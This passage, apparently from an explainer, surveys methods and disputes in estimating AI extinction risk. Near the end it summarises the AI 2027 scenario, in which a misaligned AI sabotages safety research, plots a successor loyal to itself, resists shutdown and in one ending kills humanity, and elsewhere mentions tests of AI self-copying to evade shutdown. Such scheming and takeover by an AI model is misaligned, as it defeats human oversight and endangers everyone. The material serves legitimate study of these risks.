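The mistake is to use 74.5% for every safeguard. If the first one fails, that is evidence that the people in charge are careless, so the second has an 83% chance of failing. The chance rises to 89% for the third after two failures, and to 99% for the tenth after nine. Multiplying these rising probabilities gives the correct 45%.

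Real safeguards can also depend on each other in the opposite direction, with one more likely to fail because another worked. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so people aren't alarmed enough to ban research on more powerful systems, as they might have been if the city had been destroyed. In 2040, one of those systems gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

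### Adding up alternative routes

Suppose a forecaster lists eight routes by which AI could kill everyone and gives each a 2% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all eight is 0.98^8, or about 85%, so the total risk is about 15%. If no two can happen together, the total is 16%. If all eight always happen together, the total is 2%.

Routes with a shared cause fall in between. Suppose all eight require an AI that people can't switch off, which has a 10% chance of existing. If it exists, each route has a 20% chance, independently of the others. Each route still has an overall probability of 2%, but the total is 0.10 × (1 − 0.8^8), or about 8%. Adding more routes like these could never raise the total above 10%.

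Long lists of routes can also lead to the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky described. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes can make the total very large. If there are 20 independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%, the total risk is about 10%. A forecaster who gives each route 2%, out of reluctance to go lower, would get 33%. The post adds that people rarely do this calculation explicitly. More often they just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, which hides the overestimate.

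A single step in a chain can happen in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people because it would have many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. If there were four such advantages, each with an independent 50% chance of being enough, the step would have a 94% probability, but a forecaster who considered only one of them would put it at 50%.

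Blocking one route can also change the probability of the others. An AI that wanted to kill people but couldn't get biological weapons might use something else. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which letting only governments and trusted parties use the most powerful models could prevent some disasters but also concentrate power in a few hands. So a government that eliminates a 2% route may reduce the total risk by much less than two percentage points, or even increase it.

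### Soares on what has to go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5%, but calls that figure "much too low". He gives 85%, 95% and 95% for a shorter chain of steps, which multiply to about 77%. Multiplying gives a low total only if some steps are doubtful, and Soares doubts very few of them.

Soares also thinks Carlsmith has the problem backwards, because survival requires many things to go right and almost any failure leads to ruin. In his view, there has to be some way to use an AI to prevent disaster, and a leading company has to know about it and have time to do it. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The company has to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure, and it can't let its technology leak to somebody less careful. He puts the chance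 of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and Soares accepts that he can't simply multiply the odds. If humanity handles one of these problems well, it will probably handle the others well too. Suppose survival requires ten tasks to all go right, and there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent. Each task has a 95% chance of going right if humanity is competent and a 30% chance if it isn't. Each task then has a 43% chance on average, and multiplying ten of those gives a survival probability of 0.02%. The correct answer is about 12%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent.

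So Soares's pessimism depends much more on his low opinion of humanity's competence than on the length of his list. He cites the American response to Covid, in which the government restricted private testing early in the pandemic. Someone who thinks governments and companies would handle AI much better than that can accept every item on the list and still expect to survive.

The list also assumes that a misaligned AI would win if it tried to take over. Bentham's Bulldog gives humanity a 20% chance in that case, and the superforecasters seem far more hopeful. Some of the tasks may not be necessary either, since a very good technical solution could make up for a badly run company, as Soares acknowledges.

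### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival, describing four "survival stories" in which humanity escapes destruction by AI. In the first, technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the second, cultural plateau, humanity bans research into AI that powerful. In the third, alignment, powerful AIs exist but have goals that keep them from destroying us. In the fourth, oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy us.

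Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the method multiplies together the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows some of their worked examples. The middle columns give the probability that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

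| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Someone who gives each story between 5% and 25% gets a p(doom) between about 32% and 81%. (The paper puts the lower end at 24%, but 0.75^4 is about 0.32.)

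Cappelen and colleagues conclude that p(doom) is probably at least 5%. Suppose we are fairly hopeful about the first two stories, in which AI never becomes extremely powerful, and give them an 80% chance between them. To keep p(doom) below 5%, we would have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us in the remaining 20% of cases. Cappelen and colleagues think each story faces serious problems, so that much confidence is hard to justify.

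This 5% isn't comparable with Carlsmith's because it covers the next few thousand years, while his stops at 2070. It also includes a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, though not one in which AIs merely hold political power.

Some readers will find 75% reasonable. The arithmetic only shows what they have to believe, so persuading them also requires the paper's separate case against each survival story. The argument still makes it harder to dismiss AI risk as speculative without saying how humanity would survive, since the survival stories are speculative too.

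### Choosing between the framings

Saying that disaster requires A, B and C to happen is logically equivalent to saying that we survive if any one of them doesn't. Carlsmith rewrote his argument in several ways to check for framing effects. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives about a 5% chance of disaster, and a version in terms of survival gives about a 95% chance of survival. But he had adjusted his figures to agree with each other, so he didn't expect this to remove much bias.

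The framings do differ in what they assume about everything the forecaster left out. Carlsmith's chain is closer to assuming that humanity stays safe unless several things go wrong, as a parked car stays where it is, while Soares and the survival stories are closer to assuming that catastrophe follows unless several things go right, as a plane in the air crashes unless someone lands it.

The better comparison probably depends on whether a superintelligence already exists. Nobody has built one today, and none would appear if everyone stopped trying, so the car fits better now. If a superintelligence existed and its goals conflicted with ours, the plane would fit better, because survival would require somebody to control it or change its goals. People who doubt that a powerful AI would have such goals can reject the plane comparison even if a superintelligence existed.

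The choice of end date also affects the estimate. In *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith's argument is about avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If people reach 2070 with dangerous AIs still around and no good way to control them, that would count as a success in Carlsmith's chain. Lifland thinks this may bias estimates downward.

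We can also check whether each step is necessary. Carlsmith admits that his aren't. For example, somebody could build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. Bentham's Bulldog's second and third steps have a similar gap. Harms points out that even if the vast majority of superintelligences were safe, a single rogue with a weapon that could kill all life might be enough.

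Omitting a route to disaster makes Carlsmith's estimate too low, while omitting a route to survival makes Cappelen and colleagues' estimates too high. They accept that there may be other survival stories and leave readers to add them. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve every p(doom) in the table, reducing the moderate optimist's to about 3%. Nobody knows how many routes of either kind are missing, so it makes sense to calculate the risk both ways and treat a large gap between the results as a sign of a problem with one of the lists.

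### A general factor of doom

All these calculations assume that people judge each step on its merits. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspects that many people instead start with an overall feeling about how bad things are, and that their answers to specific questions mostly express that feeling.

The idea came from a survey about geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet. Climate experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering than their more optimistic colleagues. Heninger expected the opposite, since people who think the current plan is failing should be more interested in another one. A general factor of doom would explain the result, because experts who are pessimistic about climate change would be pessimistic about the remedy too. But there are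 other possible explanations, such as some experts fearing that geoengineering research would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

Heninger lists nine questions about AI that could show the same pattern, including how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to enforce good rules on AI research. Some of the answers should be related, but it would be surprising if all nine were. Heninger has the impression that many people's answers are correlated, though he says he has no good evidence for this. He checked three pairs of questions in a survey of machine learning researchers and saw no correlation. He wasn't sure what to make of that, since those researchers may not have thought about the questions in much detail.

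Answers can be correlated without being biased. Someone who agrees with Soares about humanity's competence has a good reason to be gloomy about both company management and government regulation. That reason doesn't apply to a technical question such as how soon AGI will arrive, so someone who also gives the gloomiest answer to that question may be relying on mood.

Multiplying probabilities amplifies the effect of a forecaster's mood. If a gloomy mood raises each of six probabilities by a fifth, their product roughly triples. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. If all six answers come from one feeling, they provide about as much information as a single guess at p(doom), although they look like a detailed analysis.

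Heninger suggests choosing a gloomy or a hopeful answer at random for each of the nine questions, then trying to write a plausible future that fits all of them. There are 512 combinations, including one in which AGI arrives very soon and is hard to align, but governments regulate it well. A forecaster who finds only the all-gloomy and all-hopeful futures plausible should suspect that the nine answers aren't separate judgments.

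## Whether an event without precedent can have a probability

To calculate the total risk from AI, a forecaster has to put a probability on events that have never happened, such as people building a superintelligence and then losing control of it. Some critics think nobody can forecast such events. Others accept that forecasters can state numbers but don't think governments should act on them. Many forecasters reply that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that a rough number is better than none.

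### Predicting what nobody has invented

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that we have no rational basis for worrying that AI will become smarter than us. People who expect this to happen by 2030 usually assume that AIs will build smarter AIs, which will build even smarter ones. She objects that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to perform for this, because anyone who could would already have built the smarter machine. She calls the prediction "purely speculative" and concludes that doom scenarios that depend on it shouldn't concern us.

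Her colleague Olle Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this argument relies on only one fact about smarter-than-human AI, which is that it doesn't exist yet. The argument would therefore rule out concern about any future technology, and even long-term forecasts of economic growth, since growth comes mainly from new technology.

Häggström's other example is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, which nobody had built. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to dismiss the idea and the warning had no rational basis.

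The comparison with the 1939 letter makes predictions about AI look slightly better grounded than they are, because by then physicists had split uranium and could explain how a bomb might work. Nobody can explain in that much detail how an AI would improve itself. But AI companies can build a system without being able to say how it works, because they set up a training process that automatically searches for the operations the system will perform.

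The philosopher Karl Popper made an older and more careful argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover only later, so nobody can predict the future course of history. Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* gives a similar example, in which a Stone Age forecaster has to predict the wheel, but anyone who can describe a wheel already knows roughly how to make one.

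Popper's argument works against predicting what a discovery will be, but it is much weaker against predicting that somebody will make one. We can expect better batteries in 2035 without knowing their chemistry. Popper also accepted predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has that form, although it lacks the tested theory he would have wanted behind it.

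So Hattiangadi's argument doesn't show that forecasting superintelligence is impossible. Häggström's reply doesn't establish whether superintelligence is likely by 2030, and he recommends using the technical research on AI that improves AI to settle that question.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The **safe uncertainty fallacy** is the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander named it in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that extinction from AI is a "distant possibility", like every other future we might imagine. He concluded that we should "take the plunge".

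Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but we wouldn't conclude that we were safe. We also couldn't justify a 1% estimate of the danger by listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want, because the length of that list depends only on how inventive we are.

Cowen's defenders could look for a **reference class**, a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since it began farming, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in our ancestry, which suggests a risk near 100%. (Biologists might object that a species that evolves into another hasn't been wiped out by it.) To choose between these classes, we have to argue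 about which one AI resembles more, and that is what people already disagreed about.

Uncertainty can't justify alarm by itself, either. Alexander suggests giving 50% to a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". With AI, the answer would depend on how we divide the possible futures, which is also the problem with the principle of indifference. Alexander's own estimate at the time was 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

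Cowen also made the better point that it's much easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society would hold together. If he's right, people who argue about AI for long enough will tend to become too pessimistic. That is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk somewhat, but it doesn't tell us what the estimate should be.

### Past cases, theories and track records

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on p(doom), though they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They argue that if a government restricts what people can do, such as releasing an AI model for anyone to download, it owes them a justification that doesn't depend on someone's hunch. They consider whether past cases, a theory or a forecaster's track record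 could provide one.

Forecasters have tried several reference classes for AI catastrophe, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these tells us how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help much. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's technology.

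A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They can also calculate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global disaster. For AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

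The remaining option is to trust people who have forecast other things well. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to believe about such small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around 100 million questions to show, with a standard scoring method, that the other forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of overestimate.

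This conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Suppose the cautious forecaster instead gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that almost never happen, and so expected about three of them to happen. If those estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance (0.99^300) of none happening, so 300 non-events would be good evidence of overestimation. Narayanan and Kapoor's more convincing objection is that being good at forecasting floods and plane crashes might not make anyone good at forecasting AI.

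Results from the 2022 tournament support them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, has scored 38 of the questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

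Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think that doing so would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether good policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. They argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which partly answers the commenter. But that is a political principle, and someone who thinks the danger is severe could reasonably put the burden on the companies creating it.

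### Rival theories that fit the same facts

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) explains why more evidence might not make forecasters agree. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks produce roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, because everyone uses the same physics and new observations keep correcting the estimate. According to the essay, p(doom) isn't canonical, because people start from different theories and the evidence doesn't favor any of them.

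The argument uses **Bayes factors**. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable an observation is under one theory than under another. When we make the observation, we multiply our odds for the first theory over the second by this factor. If the observation is equally probable under both theories, the factor is 1 and our odds should stay the same.

Suppose a gloomy theory of AI gives an 80% chance of catastrophe and a hopeful one gives 1%. Anna is 90% confident in the gloomy theory, so her p(doom) is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 72%. Ben is only 10% confident in it, so his is about 9%. Another year passes without a catastrophe, which both theories predicted. Anna will stay at 72% and Ben at 9% for as long as both theories make the same predictions.

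Some events could even make Anna and Ben disagree more. If a new AI finds a huge number of security flaws in software, Anna might see this as proof that AI is getting ahead of our ability to control it, while Ben might see it as a warning that will finally get governments to act.

The essay also criticizes definitions of catastrophe such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Observers could never confirm that a loss was permanent, because people might recover later. Forecasters can largely avoid this problem by asking about an event with a deadline, such as whether AI will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

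The claim about evidence is harder to accept. The essay's mathematics shows what follows if the Bayes factor stays close to 1, but not that it will stay there. Theories of AI catastrophe include claims about what training does to a model's goals and how people react to danger, and we can check some of these today. In one experiment, for example, training a model to write insecure code also made it say that AIs should enslave humans. Such evidence may be weak, but it isn't equally likely under every theory.

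The essay proposes that rivals agree in advance on a warning sign and on what it would mean. One example is an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own initiative. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that this is five times as probable under the gloomy theory. If it happened, Anna's p(doom) would rise to 78% and Ben's to 29%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise them to 80% and 59%.

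### Forecasts from the 1970s

The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks that numbers make predictions of doom seem more authoritative than they are. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares today's AI forecasts with earlier warnings about overpopulation. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* then supported similar fears with a computer simulation called World3, in which exponential growth led to environmental collapse. Recht argues that charts and simulations create an "illusory objectivity" that makes a political choice look technical and so excludes people without the right expertise.

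A simulation does only work out the consequences of its assumptions, but Recht's two examples have fared differently. The famines were far smaller than Ehrlich predicted, partly because farmers greatly increased their yields. *The Limits to Growth* mostly put the crisis in the 21st century, so we can't yet count it as a failure. The comparison counts against AI forecasts only if they share one of Ehrlich's mistakes, such as extending a trend without considering how people will respond.

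Recht also says that scenarios such as AI 2027 are "design documents, not forecasts", because they are based on what AI companies say they want to build. We shouldn't be very impressed when such predictions come true, since the companies are spending trillions of dollars to make them come true. But plans can be good evidence. If a developer has the money, the land and the drawings for a 40-story tower, we can reasonably forecast a tower. In the same way, the companies' plans support the parts of AI 2027 about what AI will be able to do. They give much less support to the ending, because almost nobody plans to build an AI that kills its makers, although Recht suspects technologists of wanting machines to rule.

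### Degrees of belief

People who think a rough number is useful usually mean a **subjective probability**, which measures how strongly someone believes something. If you think $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 10%. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but we can compare extinction to a random draw instead. If extinction by 2036 would surprise you exactly as much as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten, your probability of extinction by then is 10%.

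The main argument for stating such a probability is that people already rely on one. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. If they did, others could challenge the figure.

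Critics worry that a number will seem better founded than it is. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that if the question is too complicated, "why not just make up a number". Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone gives an implausible claim a modest-sounding probability, such as 1%, without offering much new evidence for it. Because the stakes are enormous, even that probability can seem to make the claim a serious concern. This is a good objection to giving a number without reasons, though the claim that the risk is negligible needs reasons too.

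#### Ranges instead of single numbers

A range can show how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the example of a six-sided die. You've seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so Lohn calls 1/6 your Belief that a star will come up. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you've seen has a star.

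Lohn suggests asking experts to state the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and how much they don't know as three shares that add up to 1. The probability is then the first share divided by the sum of the first two. Suppose two experts both put the evidence for a catastrophe at 0.0005. One puts the evidence against it at 0.4995, which gives a probability of 0.1%. The other puts it at 0.0015 and assigns the remaining 0.998 to what they don't know, which gives 25%. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 although they agree about the evidence for a catastrophe, so they could save time by discussing only the evidence against it.

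This method still requires guesswork. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each expert adds separate evidence. If the remainder counts as evidence against a catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules we use.

#### What a range implies for action

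A wide range of probabilities can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, whatever that risk is. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save an expected 82,000 lives if the risk is 0.1% and about 20 million if the risk is 25%. If the measure did as much harm as 50,000 deaths, it would be worth it at both ends of the range, so people wouldn't need to agree on p(doom). If it did as much harm as a million deaths, it would be worth it only if the risk were above about 1.2%. People would then need to agree on whether the risk is above that level, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

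Knowing what the measure would achieve is harder. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the figure is about 820,000. Both figures depend on an estimate of how much the mathematics would help, and nobody has a track record of making such estimates either.

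Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if this kind of calculation also counts everyone who might ever be born, even a minuscule probability of extinction makes preventing it everyone's top priority all the time. The example above avoids this by counting only people alive now. Planners can also use methods that don't require probabilities.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree about AI because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a test of this idea that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours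 on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

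Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Their forecasts were also surprisingly similar on some questions. The skeptics saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88% chance. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

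The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups. Much of the remaining disagreement seemed to come from general views about the world. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Neither side could show that its reference class was the right one.

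The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how common such disagreement is. But the disagreement is about more than moral values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also found that people mostly disagreed about causes and predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys separate out one of those causes, the speed of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of a panel that the institute questioned in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. So two experts with very different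 overall estimates might agree about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be and disagree only about when it will arrive.

### Estimates from individuals

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. The table compares this with other estimates, including two from *My views on “doom”*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in 2023.

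| Forecaster | Event | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI leaves his readers dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | One year | Perhaps 20% |
| Alexander, as reported by Pinker | AI wipes out humanity | None given | 20% to 33% |
| Christiano | Most humans die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labor obsolete | 20% |
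| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | The same | 46% |

The first four figures describe very different levels of danger, though they look fairly similar. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year, whereas Shlegeris gives 20% for a single year and for a much broader event. Christiano's estimate more than doubles when the event changes from most people dying to lasting damage of any kind. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% is for a permanent loss of human power by 2070.

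These differences can get lost when other people repeat the numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" but isn't based on data. The article quotes the words "within the next decade" but then describes the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four.

The people in the table aren't a random sample, either. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic is more likely to work on AI safety, and then spends a lot of time with others who think the same. They also know far more about AI than most people do, so it would be a mistake to ignore their estimates. But high numbers from four such people are weaker evidence than the same numbers from four strangers who reached them independently.

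### Estimates from language models

Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the psychologist Julian Kauk (2026) gave 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The models had to estimate the probability that future AI advances will, at any time, cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting, from none to the maximum, and also asked for a 90% interval and the most likely cause.

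The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 human researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

If the models were independent experts, this would be impressively precise. Their answers have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so the standard error of their average would be 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 points. But averaging only removes errors that the models don't share, and they learned from much of the same text. When n estimates have errors with a correlation of r between any two of them, they are worth about as much as

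n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. If r is 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so many of the models may simply be repeating published human estimates.

A few results are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest prices to 13% at the most expensive. Perhaps more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, or perhaps companies train their expensive models differently. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the intervals. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, without giving higher estimates, which could mean that their training data overlap more. Researchers could test for repetition by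 removing published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether it still answers 10%.

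## Testing predictions of catastrophe against events

Nobody can check a p(doom) of 10% against the outcome. Survival would be consistent with the estimate, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check it. But people can test the theory behind the estimate if it predicts smaller events that would come first. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, but also lets people use more events as evidence for or against it.

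Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities for next year's best AI score on a programming test.

| Best score | Fast-progress theory | Slow-progress theory |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 60% | 10% |
| 60% to 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Below 60% | 10% | 60% |

If the best score is 85%, the Bayes factor is 6 in favor of the fast-progress theory, and someone who began at even odds should give that theory about an 86% chance. A score of 50% would favor the slow-progress theory by six to one, and a score of 70% would leave the odds unchanged. A third forecaster who gives each range one chance in three can never be very wrong. But even a score of 85% would favor that forecast over the slow-progress theory by only about 3.3 to one.

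A second test with the same result would make the odds 36 to 1, but only if the two results are independent given each theory. If one new training method raised both scores, the second result adds much less evidence.

### The story in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is the best-known attempt to write a forecast of AI catastrophe that can be checked against events. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and got comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the darker one first because it seemed most plausible, then added a more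 hopeful one that starts from the same premises.

AI 2027 gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", although it calls its story one of many possible futures and its writers' median dates for AGI were later than 2027. They trust the part up to the end of 2026 most, because it mainly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research, and they think events could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than in the story. For late 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than they are, which they compare to predicting a much better chess player's moves. They still added details, because much of the project's value would be lost if the story stopped at "the AI finds a way to win".

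The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI assistants can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. In early 2026 it uses a model called Agent-1 to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the normal pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which programs better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-3 can reason by passing itself long lists of numbers that people can't read, so it doesn't have to write out its reasoning in English. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's algorithmic progress every week.

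Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, rewarded answers that merely looked honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. It is caught when Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if they had been using their intelligence to sabotage it. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* in October. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

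The two endings separate at this point. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to gather power for Agent-4, and by the end of 2030 the AIs have killed everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and humans stay in control. The team, the AI Futures Project, says the slowdown ending isn't its policy recommendation. It has since published other stories, including *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind.

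### Grading the first year

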